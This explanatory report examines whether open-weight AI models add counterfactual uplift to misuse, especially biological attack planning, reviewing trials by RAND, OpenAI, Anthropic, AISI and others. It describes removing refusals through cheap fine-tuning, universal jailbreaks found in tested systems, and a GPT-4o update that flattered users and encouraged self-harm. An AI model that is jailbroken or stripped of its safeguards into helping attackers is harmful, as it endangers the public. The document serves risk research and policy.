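# Do Open-Weight AI Models Add to Misuse? The Evidence on Counterfactual Uplift

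## What counterfactual uplift means and how it is measured

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that a model uses to turn a question into an answer, so anyone with a copy of them has the working model. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a licensed host. People use it through an app or a programming interface, where the company can monitor what they do and cut them off.

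Counterfactual uplift is how much a model increases someone's chance of causing harm, compared with what they could do without it. A model can answer a dangerous question correctly and still give no uplift if a web search finds the same answer just as fast. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much uplift people get from open-weight models when they attempt crime, attacks or abuse.

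"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access, from models no outsider can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to weights alone, and then to weights with the training code and data. Most public releases include only the weights, which are enough for misuse. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without releasing the weights. This makes the distinction between open and closed models slightly less sharp, because fine-tuning can weaken a closed model's safeguards too.

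### Why safeguards come off and copies stay out

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse some requests, runs separate filters over what users type and what the model writes, and watches accounts for signs of abuse. The filters and monitoring run on the company's machines, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this step trivial.

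Refusals are harder to remove, since training builds them into the weights. But users can change the weights, and further training can teach the model to comply again. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a tamper-resistant design can at most make this laborious. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for users to draw out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count this among the most durable defenses, though a user can still give the model the missing material.

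Most people have neither the skill nor the patience to retrain a model, but they may not need to. Tse and colleagues, in a framework written for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that one capable team can strip the safeguards and re-release the model, and ordinary users then only have to download it. However, the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk at the frontier among well-resourced actors.

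Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers. Deletion does little against a determined person, who can look for a copy that someone else saved or reposted. Developers also cannot force people who prefer the old version to use a corrected one.

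### Uplift as a difference between two probabilities

These properties explain why open weights might add to misuse. To find out whether they do, and by how much, one has to compare. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, framed the question as one of marginal risk: how much open models raise the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. Uplift is the same idea at the level of a person attempting something:

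Uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Here P stands for probability. Dividing the first probability by the second, instead of subtracting, gives the risk ratio:

Risk ratio = P(success with the model) ÷ P(success without it)

In a hypothetical example, 5% of people who attempt a harmful task succeed with only the internet to help them. The success rate is 8% with a closed model whose safeguards are on, and 9% with a modified open model, meaning an open-weight model that someone has retrained or altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

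| Comparison | Uplift | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Modified open model against the internet alone | 4 points | 1.8 |
| Safeguarded closed model against the internet alone | 3 points | 1.6 |
| Modified open model against the safeguarded closed model | 1 point | about 1.1 |

A newspaper could truthfully report, from the same figures, either that the open model raises the success rate by 80% or that releasing the weights added one percentage point. The 80% increase equals four percentage points, three of which would have occurred even if nobody had published any weights.

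A ratio of 1.8 can describe a rise from 5% to 9% or from 5 in a million to 9 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Neither the ratio nor the absolute increase in the success rate reflects how many people try. If a thousand people attempt the task in the invented case, the open model yields 40 more successes than the internet alone. If another thousand try because the model is free and private, 90 of them also succeed, but the uplift per attempt is unchanged.

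Few studies can observe a completed harm, so researchers often measure a proxy, such as the quality of a plan, the share of steps a person completes or the time taken. The same subtraction then gives the uplift on that proxy, but researchers still have to argue that the proxy tracks real harm.

Organizations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. The name is also misleading because access to a model does not always improve performance, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, so uplift can be zero or negative.

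### The internet or a closed model

There are two main baselines for measuring uplift. Comparison with an internet-only control group, whose members may search the web but may not use a language model, shows what a model adds to a world without such models. Comparison with what the same person could get from closed models with their safeguards on isolates what releasing the weights added. This closed-model baseline is usually more relevant to deciding whether to publish weights, but it is also less stable.

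The weakness of this comparison is that its result can change when only the closed model changes. If the closed developer tightens its safeguards until its model gives a would-be attacker nothing useful, success with closed access falls back to 5%, and the open model's uplift rises from 1 point to 4. If instead a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, defeats those safeguards entirely, and the closed model is the more capable of the two, success with it might reach 10%, making the open model's uplift minus 1 point. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer by nature; how well its safeguards work should be investigated.

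Uplift can also be measured against open-weight models already in circulation, though this baseline is contentious. If an equally capable model is already widely available, a new release adds little. This reasoning is sound for a single release but can be badly misleading over a series of them. If each of ten successive models adds 1 point over the one before, no developer reports more than 1 point, even though the total has risen by 10. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic and finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. Some compare a model with human performance, others with an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises the same concern about companies' safety policies, which often leave unclear whether the baseline already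 includes existing AI.

Open weights make the problem worse because a published model stays in the baseline permanently, whereas a provider can withdraw a closed model and lower the baseline again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this reason that developers should not justify a new open-weight release merely by comparing it with their previous one. Still, few people want to give up marginal comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, calls the approach sensible in general, and marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. Readers need to see the baseline alongside any marginal risk estimate.

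### Uplift trials

Four kinds of evidence bear on these probabilities: uplift trials, red-team exercises, capability tests of the model alone, and incident records. Only trials are designed to estimate both probabilities. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model and give everyone the same task. Ideally, graders score the results without knowing which tools each participant had. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated. With it, the groups differ systematically only in their access to the model. To isolate the effect of open weights, a trial needs a comparison group using a safeguarded closed model, in addition to one using only the internet.

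The uplift estimated from such a trial depends partly on chance. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone, and 9 of another 100 succeed with a modified open model. The estimated uplift is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly -3 to +11 points. If researchers repeated the whole trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true uplift. The interval in this example includes a slight reduction in success, no effect, and an uplift more than twice the estimate.

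Statistical significance reduces the same information to a yes or no. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. In the invented trial it is about 0.27, well above the conventional cutoff of 0.05, so researchers would call the result not statistically significant, or a null result. This would not show that the model has no effect, especially because a trial with a small sample has little statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect size and its interval along with the exact p-value, and proposes a stricter cutoff of 0.005 for new claims about AI. It also recommends that any headline claim name the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the alternative and the study period, none of which appear in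 a claim like "AI helps attackers".

Randomization does not solve every problem with uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running such trials, and much of what they heard concerned how trials differ from real-world misuse. Researchers cannot recruit malicious actors, so they recruit students or professionals. They also have to narrow a task to make it testable, so finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on others. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, which may change how hard they try. They also differ in how well they use one, and a novice today may do much better after six months of practice.

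Participants in the control group can use a chatbot at home much more easily than those in a drug trial can get the experimental drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly build AI into their results, so even a participant who follows the "internet only" rule may get some AI help. If the model does help, this contamination tends to reduce the measured uplift. A provider may also update a closed model during a study, whereas a downloaded model stays the same.

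According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, a rigorous trial can also take many weeks, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether trials in biology overstate or understate real-world effects.

### Red-team exercises, tests of the model alone, and incident records

In a red-team exercise, people play attackers to see what a model would help them do. The format suits open-ended problems because testers can change tactics, combine tools and follow up on partial answers. They may also find a route to misuse that no trial designer thought to include. Most exercises lack a controlled comparison, however. If an expert team produces an alarming plan with a model's help, the result shows what the experts and the model can do together, but not how far the experts would have got alone. Adding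 comparable teams without the model, and assigning people to teams at random, brings an exercise close to a trial.

In a capability test, evaluators give questions or tasks directly to the model and score its answers, with no human attacker involved. These tests are easy enough to repeat for every new release and to run on both open and closed models, so they are the most convenient way to check whether an open-weight model can do anything a closed one cannot. But testing an open-weight model as released can mislead, because the model may refuse a task and a user could remove that refusal. Tse and colleagues say that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on the worst case. They recommend that evaluators also tamper with the model to estimate what an attacker might extract. One method is malicious fine-tuning, which means training the model further to make it as capable as possible at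 a harmful task.

A benchmark score measures a model's performance, not how much the model helps a person using it. Someone may misread a correct answer or lack the equipment to act on it. Low scores can be reassuring, and METR recalls that until recently companies could point to models doing worse than experts on biology benchmarks as a reason to rule out some risks. High scores remove that reassurance without showing how much better anyone would do with the model.

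Of the four, only incident records start from real offenders causing real harm. They include police cases, reports to hotlines and companies' accounts of abuse they have stopped. These records can establish that misuse happens and sometimes which tool someone used, but not what would have happened without that tool. A fraudster who wrote messages with a model might have written them by hand. Where a type of harm is older than language models, however, its history can help estimate how much would occur without them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses past cases and historical rates to estimate the risk in a scenario without language models before working out how much the models add.

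For rare catastrophes, there may be no relevant cases. Records of misuse are also skewed toward closed models, regardless of which models offenders prefer, because a company that hosts a closed model can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds. The developer of an open-weight model, as Kapoor and colleagues explain, does not by default see what people do with it. Misuse on a private computer is recorded only if other evidence of it comes from a victim, an investigator or the offender.

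## Three views of what the evidence shows

The evidence on open-weight models has large gaps because rigorous trials are slow and misuse on a private computer rarely leaves a record. Some researchers argue that, apart from a few kinds of abuse, nobody has shown that open weights add much risk. Others think open weights already help people do serious harm, or soon will, and that waiting for proof is a mistake because no one can take a release back. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the *International AI Safety Report* find that the added risk varies by type of harm and changes as models improve. The camps overlap, and a few people have worked on papers in more than one.

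### Added risk has not been shown

Kapoor and colleagues made the general case in February 2024. The 25 authors came mostly from universities and nonprofits, with a few from companies such as Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. They borrowed a method from computer security and listed six things that an analysis of misuse should cover:

1. who would do what, and with what resources
2. how much risk existed before open models
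3. what defenses existed already
4. what evidence there is that open models add to the risk
5. how easily society could defend against the addition
6. which assumptions and uncertainties the analysis rests on

They then checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from phishing to bioweapons. Six did not cover the whole list. They concluded that current research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish by itself that open models made things worse.

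This is partly an argument about the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues place it on those who want restrictions, because restrictions could sacrifice the benefits of open weights. Open weights let outsiders inspect a model, let scientists repeat each other's experiments, and let a hospital or bank use AI without sending its data to another company. A law that held developers responsible for everything users did with a model would be nearly impossible for an open developer to obey. Also, if lack of information is not what stops most would-be attackers, strengthening later defenses could make more sense than restricting models, because those defenses work whether or not the attacker used AI.

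The paper also included its own assessments of two cases. It rated the added risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. This rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not shift the balance sharply toward attackers. The paper rated the added risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

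*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about biology. It found four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Three compared the chatbot with the internet, and none reported a statistically significant advantage for the chatbot. The paper also argued more broadly that planning is only an early step. An attacker must then produce a living agent, test it and release it, which takes materials, a laboratory and skills learned through practice. Making planning easier may change little if a later step stops almost everyone.

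Suppose, for illustration, that a model doubles a person's chance of producing a sound plan, from 10% to 20%, and that only one in a thousand people with a sound plan can carry it out. The chance of a successful attack rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The difficulty of carrying out a plan keeps the absolute uplift tiny, but even a tiny increase could matter if a successful attack killed millions.

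Peppin and colleagues called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and said that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their co-authors included Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led the February paper, and Stephen Casper of MIT. All three later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. In that edition, Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one reasonable approach, but warn that it is hard to estimate and that small increases can add up. A disclaimer says that the text need not represent any individual writer's views, so the report is weak evidence that any of the three has changed his mind. Casper has been more explicit in the 2026 paper discussed earlier, on which he is first author and which concludes that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards.

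### Open weights give dangerous help that nobody can withdraw

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and his group made the opposing case (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They noted that training Llama 2 70B, then the largest model with public weights, cost Meta an estimated $5 million, while producing a version that ignored its safety training cost about $200. At a hackathon about the 1918 influenza virus, the altered version helped participants whom the original mostly refused. The group concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread dangerous abilities "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

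That conclusion is a forecast based on the group's observation that safeguards can be removed cheaply and its expectation that later models would know more and make fewer mistakes. The group considered the forecast urgent because defense against biological threats is slow. Coronavirus variants spread around the world in weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year. The group proposed making developers liable for all misuse of released weights that causes damage above a set level.

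In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a May 2025 presentation to the California State Assembly, Esvelt (2025) said that models could give most malicious actors only limited help, and that the small uplift found in published studies was arguably accurate for early 2024. He suggested that people were not getting more out of the models because the models made too many errors and users did not yet know how to get useful answers from them. Neither obstacle seems likely to last. If progress continued at the same rate, he expected substantial uplift within one to three years, or between May 2026 and May 2028. Developers of closed models had repeatedly patched them after testers found dangerous answers. Nobody could do that for open-weight models, although these were still less capable.

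Esvelt also raised a problem with asking for proof first. Developers are unlikely to hold back a model without strong evidence that it could cause a catastrophe, and producing that evidence would almost certainly mean disclosing how to cause one. This makes it very hard to present the whole case in public. Outsiders also cannot check the most alarming claims, so they have to decide how far to trust the people making them.

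In 2025 a commentator whose main worry was AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, estimated that releasing open-weight models above a certain capability threshold would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-safeguarded closed models had that capability. The threshold comes from the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic. A model crosses it if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological or similar weapon. The estimated death toll is an average over many possible years, most without an attack and a few catastrophic.

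The calculation uses Covid-19's death toll of around 30 million and assumes that the chance of a comparable pandemic rises by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%, or some possibility of a much deadlier pandemic. The result depends heavily on how many minimally competent people would try to cause a pandemic, which nobody knows. Skeptics point out that terrorists have long had cheap ways to kill large numbers of people and have rarely used them.

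Despite the estimated deaths, the commentator thought that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under control, and they show the public what AI can do. Both might reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which the commentator put at roughly 30%. Because of the deaths, the commentator declined to campaign for such releases, but advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against them either. One objection is that outside safety researchers mostly use small open models, so releasing the largest ones may add little safety. Accepting the deaths in return for a lower takeover risk also makes sense only to someone who thinks takeover is fairly likely, because otherwise the deaths are most of what is left to consider.

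### The answer differs by domain and changes with time

Bengio and colleagues give no single verdict on misuse. They describe scams and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, though without good data on how common they are. Evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks has grown. In biology, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The balance of benefit and risk for open weights depends on what a model can do, and the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk if the model is too weak to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. They make no policy recommendations.

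The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has measured some of these differences. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a study in which non-experts wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for a virology task. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% succeeded with the internet alone, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% succeeded with a model. In another experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge by almost the same amount as those who used a search engine, so a model's advantage over a search engine can depend on the task.

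The answer also depends on the date. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI treats this delay as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It warns against applying the figure outside cybersecurity, and it does not assume that open models will match the more recent closed ones. In April 2026, two of those closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had recorded. Because of those jumps, the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to automated searches for software flaws needs to be reassessed.

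AISI does not oppose open weights. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) calls them "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and says that no current method can guarantee their safety. Its researchers favor keeping harmful material out of the training data and giving auditors full access before release, so they can estimate the worst case through malicious fine-tuning. They also list withholding the weights of high-risk models as an option. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models worked and had little effect on other abilities, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

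### Where the views part

One disagreement is over whether a model gives people more help than a search engine does. Kapoor and colleagues stress that much of what a model knows about pathogens is already on the internet. Gopal and colleagues put more weight on a model's ability to tutor, by summarizing technical work from several fields for someone who would struggle to read it. The two sides also interpret the same estimate differently, that around 30,000 people have the skills to make a dangerous virus. Peppin and colleagues write "only 30,000" and take the figure as evidence of a high barrier. Gopal and colleagues write "as many as 30,000", and worry that models will help people who lack the training find another way. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, takes a middle position, that physical barriers "still matter, but they are weakening".

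Results from closed models also may not apply to open ones. A trial that finds uplift from a leading closed model may overstate what weaker open models can do at the time, but become a reasonable guide some months later, once open models catch up. If the closed model refused to answer, a null result can understate what an open model could do. Esvelt notes that in a trial OpenAI published in 2024, the biology PhDs used a version of GPT-4 without safeguards but the students did not. The students' results are therefore weak evidence of what novices could do with a modified open model of the same ability.

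People who expect open weights to add little often assume an attacker could get the same help from a closed model. Whether that is true depends on how well the closed model's safeguards hold. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to find one in one model but more than 7 hours in another released six months later, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find. Open weights may therefore add most where closed developers have worked hardest on their defenses, provided the open model is capable enough to help.

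People also disagree about null results. Peppin and colleagues read the early trials as a sign that chatbots did not meaningfully raise the risk, while acknowledging the small samples. Esvelt answers that OpenAI's trial found neither a significant increase nor significant evidence of equivalence. He is right about the statistics, but this does not settle what to do in the meantime. Someone who sees restrictions as burdensome will want to wait until a study finds increased risk, while someone who sees release as irreversible will want evidence of safety first.

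### What would count against each view

The claim that nobody has shown added risk would be disproved if people using a modified open model clearly outperformed both an internet-only group and a group using safeguarded closed models. In biology, the advantage would have to carry over from written plans to laboratory work. A well-investigated crime in which the offender turned to an open-weight model because closed ones had refused would also disprove it. AISI's protocol result already weakens any broad claim that models give no help beyond what the internet offers, but it does not isolate the effect of publishing weights.

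Esvelt's forecast would look wrong if, by May 2028, large trials of capable open models without safeguards had put novices' uplift in a narrow range around zero. The claim that no safeguard survives release would be weaker if a model still lacked knowledge of dangerous biology after determined retraining. If attackers could get the same help by jailbreaking closed models, the danger would remain, but there would be less reason to single out open weights. The estimate of 100,000 deaths would shrink if very few capable people wanted to attempt an attack, or if companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders much better.

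The view that the answer varies is the hardest to refute, because almost any set of results fits it. It would be weakened if uplift were much the same for biology, cyberattacks, persuasion and abusive imagery, or if uplift barely changed over several generations of models. AISI's claim that the delay between closed and open models helps defenders is easier to refute. It would be wrong if attackers could jailbreak the best closed models as soon as they came out, or if defenders did nothing useful with the extra months.

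## Biology: planning with a model or with the internet alone

The main studies of how models help people plan a biological attack include only some of the comparison groups needed to isolate the effect of open weights. Gopal and colleagues tested a modified open model but had no internet-only control group. Several later studies had that control but gave participants closed models. All of these studies, including Gopal's, evaluated written plans or answers, whereas hands-on trials such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) put novices in a laboratory.

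### A modified open model beside one that refused

Gopal and colleagues held a hackathon at MIT with 17 participants, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants played bioterrorists who were open about their aims, and tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because it killed 50 to 100 million people but would probably fail to spread today, since most people have some immunity from related strains.

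Participants typed their requests into both Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B, which usually refused, and the $200 version, which outside developers had retrained to answer anything. The team spent about $20 more training the $200 version on virology papers, but this did not appreciably change its accuracy. Participants had one to three hours and could search the web for papers and other material that the models mentioned.

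To score the results, the team privately mapped out several ways of obtaining the virus, listed the key information for each, and checked participants' chat logs against the lists. Nobody found everything needed for any route, though one person came very close. Several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with good laboratory skills. Participants lost a lot of time to false statements and invented references. When the researchers questioned the altered model themselves, they got all the information for one route in less than an hour. This shows that the model could produce the information, but the researchers, unlike a novice, already knew which answers to ignore.

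The control in this exercise was a model that refused, and all but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. This is good evidence that removing refusals changes what a model will tell people. The exercise does not provide an estimate of uplift over the internet, because no group had only the internet. Suppose participants found seven of ten checklist items. The model added little if people with a search engine would have found six in the same time, and a lot if they would have found two, and the hackathon results are consistent with either. All participants also used both versions and the web in the same session, so the checklist results do not isolate what the altered version contributed.

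Gopal and colleagues defend the design in two ways. First, they were mainly interested in future models, which they assumed would know more and have reliable safeguards. The original Llama 2 behaved much as such a model would when people asked it only openly malicious questions. The altered version represented the same future model after someone had downloaded the weights and removed the refusals. Second, they say they never claimed that models provide information people cannot get elsewhere. They argue that people use chatbots for things they could look up because it is easier, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior."

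Under the first defense, the hackathon is a rough comparison with a closed model that has perfect safeguards. But people refused by a closed model can still search the internet, so even then the proper comparison is with a separate group that has both the refusing model and a search engine. Real safeguards are also imperfect. The original Llama 2 could give the same information after a laborious jailbreak, and one participant got around its refusals. The second defense is plausible, but the hackathon did not test it. Nobody timed people working without a model or measured whether an easier search makes people more willing to attempt an attack.

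### The null results of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for the research organization RAND, included an internet-only control. Twelve teams of three each planned a biological attack on behalf of one of four fictional groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each fictional group, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. RAND did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

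Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological and operational ratings so that strong operational planning could not fully make up for weak biology. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher (p = 0.87) and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25), so neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range.

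With only four teams per condition, the trial had little statistical power. RAND's published team scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.6 to +1.8 points for the effect of LLM A, and −1.6 to +0.5 for LLM B. A gain of 1.8 points would have moved the average plan from significant flaws to modest flaws. The study therefore cannot rule out a large benefit from LLM A, although a large benefit from LLM B looks unlikely.

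Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams with less typical skills. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15, even though both teams had a chatbot. The third team was made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24, though they had relied mostly on academic papers. Only four specialists rated this plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

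RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with. Refusals could also explain the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking the answers. With an open model modified to remove refusals, teams would still have had to do that checking. The RAND result is therefore reasonable evidence about safeguarded chatbots in 2023, but weaker evidence about what the same models could have done without safeguards.

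OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, was larger and partly avoided this problem. It included 50 experts with biology PhDs and 50 students. Some people in each group had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. Graders scored their answers on a 10-point scale.

| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

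As Esvelt pointed out, only the experts had a version without safeguards, so it is hard to say why they gained more. They may have asked better questions, or the model may have answered more of their questions. The experts' results are more useful for judging open weights, because they approximate what an open-weight model as good as GPT-4 would have offered a biologist with its refusals removed.

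People have argued about whether these gains were statistically significant. OpenAI compared many outcomes, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Even if the model has no effect, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons a result would need a p-value below 0.005 to count as significant. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, summarize OpenAI's finding as mild uplift at most, and not significant after correction.

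Critics consider the correction too strict. It reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and in safety testing missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. It is also stricter than necessary when outcomes tend to rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably do. But without any correction, a company or its critics could search through dozens of results and publicize whichever one suited them. Choosing one main outcome in advance would have been better.

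The choice of cutoff does not change the size of the gains, which were all positive but less than one point on the ten-point scale. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither the RAND nor the OpenAI findings were conclusive, and that they were mainly useful for showing how to design better studies. That seems right, although the findings do make it unlikely that chatbots of that generation greatly improved people's ability to plan an attack.

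### Larger gains from newer closed models

By 2025, trials were finding much bigger differences. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. People using the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer mistakes that would have ruined their plans.

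Gupta and colleagues report ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in these trials. Each condition had only 8 to 10 people, so one or two unusually good or bad plans could have changed these ratios a lot. Opus 4 was one of the 2025 models that got extra safeguards. Anthropic added them because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help novices, which is a weaker claim than saying it would help them succeed.

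Anthropic also tested people with more training. In its 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company reported that PhD-level experts did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In a trial reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists earned 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best of these plans were not fully viable.

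The last result, a ratio of about 1.7, is lower than the 2.53 for Opus 4, but the later model was not necessarily less helpful. The tasks were different, and experts start from a higher score, which leaves less room for a large ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study.

The trials of Claude with its safeguards removed were in effect tests of a modified open model of equal ability. But no group in those trials used Claude with its normal safeguards, so they don't show how much of the same help people could have got from an ordinary Claude account.

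### Novices using ordinary closed models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models much as the public could use them. It compared 57 biology novices with and without access to several language models on eight sets of biology tasks that could be relevant to misuse. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer computing and design tasks in just one of these conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models the study names, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are all closed.

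Novices with models averaged just over 17% accuracy, roughly three and a half times the average of about 5% for those without. The study's headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. The study labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and multiplying the odds for 5% accuracy (1 to 19) by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the reported average. The improvement is still large, and even the bottom of the interval would more than double the novices' accuracy.

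On some tests, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet. These two tests cover practical laboratory problems:

| Average score | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |

The comparison slightly favors the novices, who could spend up to 90 minutes on a question, while the experts had 15 to 30. On many tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a general molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices were evidently not getting the most out of the models, as Esvelt had suggested of earlier trials, so the measured uplift may grow as users learn to use them better.

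Models gave no clear advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Everyone received the scientific paper describing the underlying method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. If so, much of a model's value to novices may lie in locating and selecting information that is already public. This gives some support to both sides of the argument about search engines, because the information was on the internet, as skeptics of uplift say, but most novices could not find or use it without help. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

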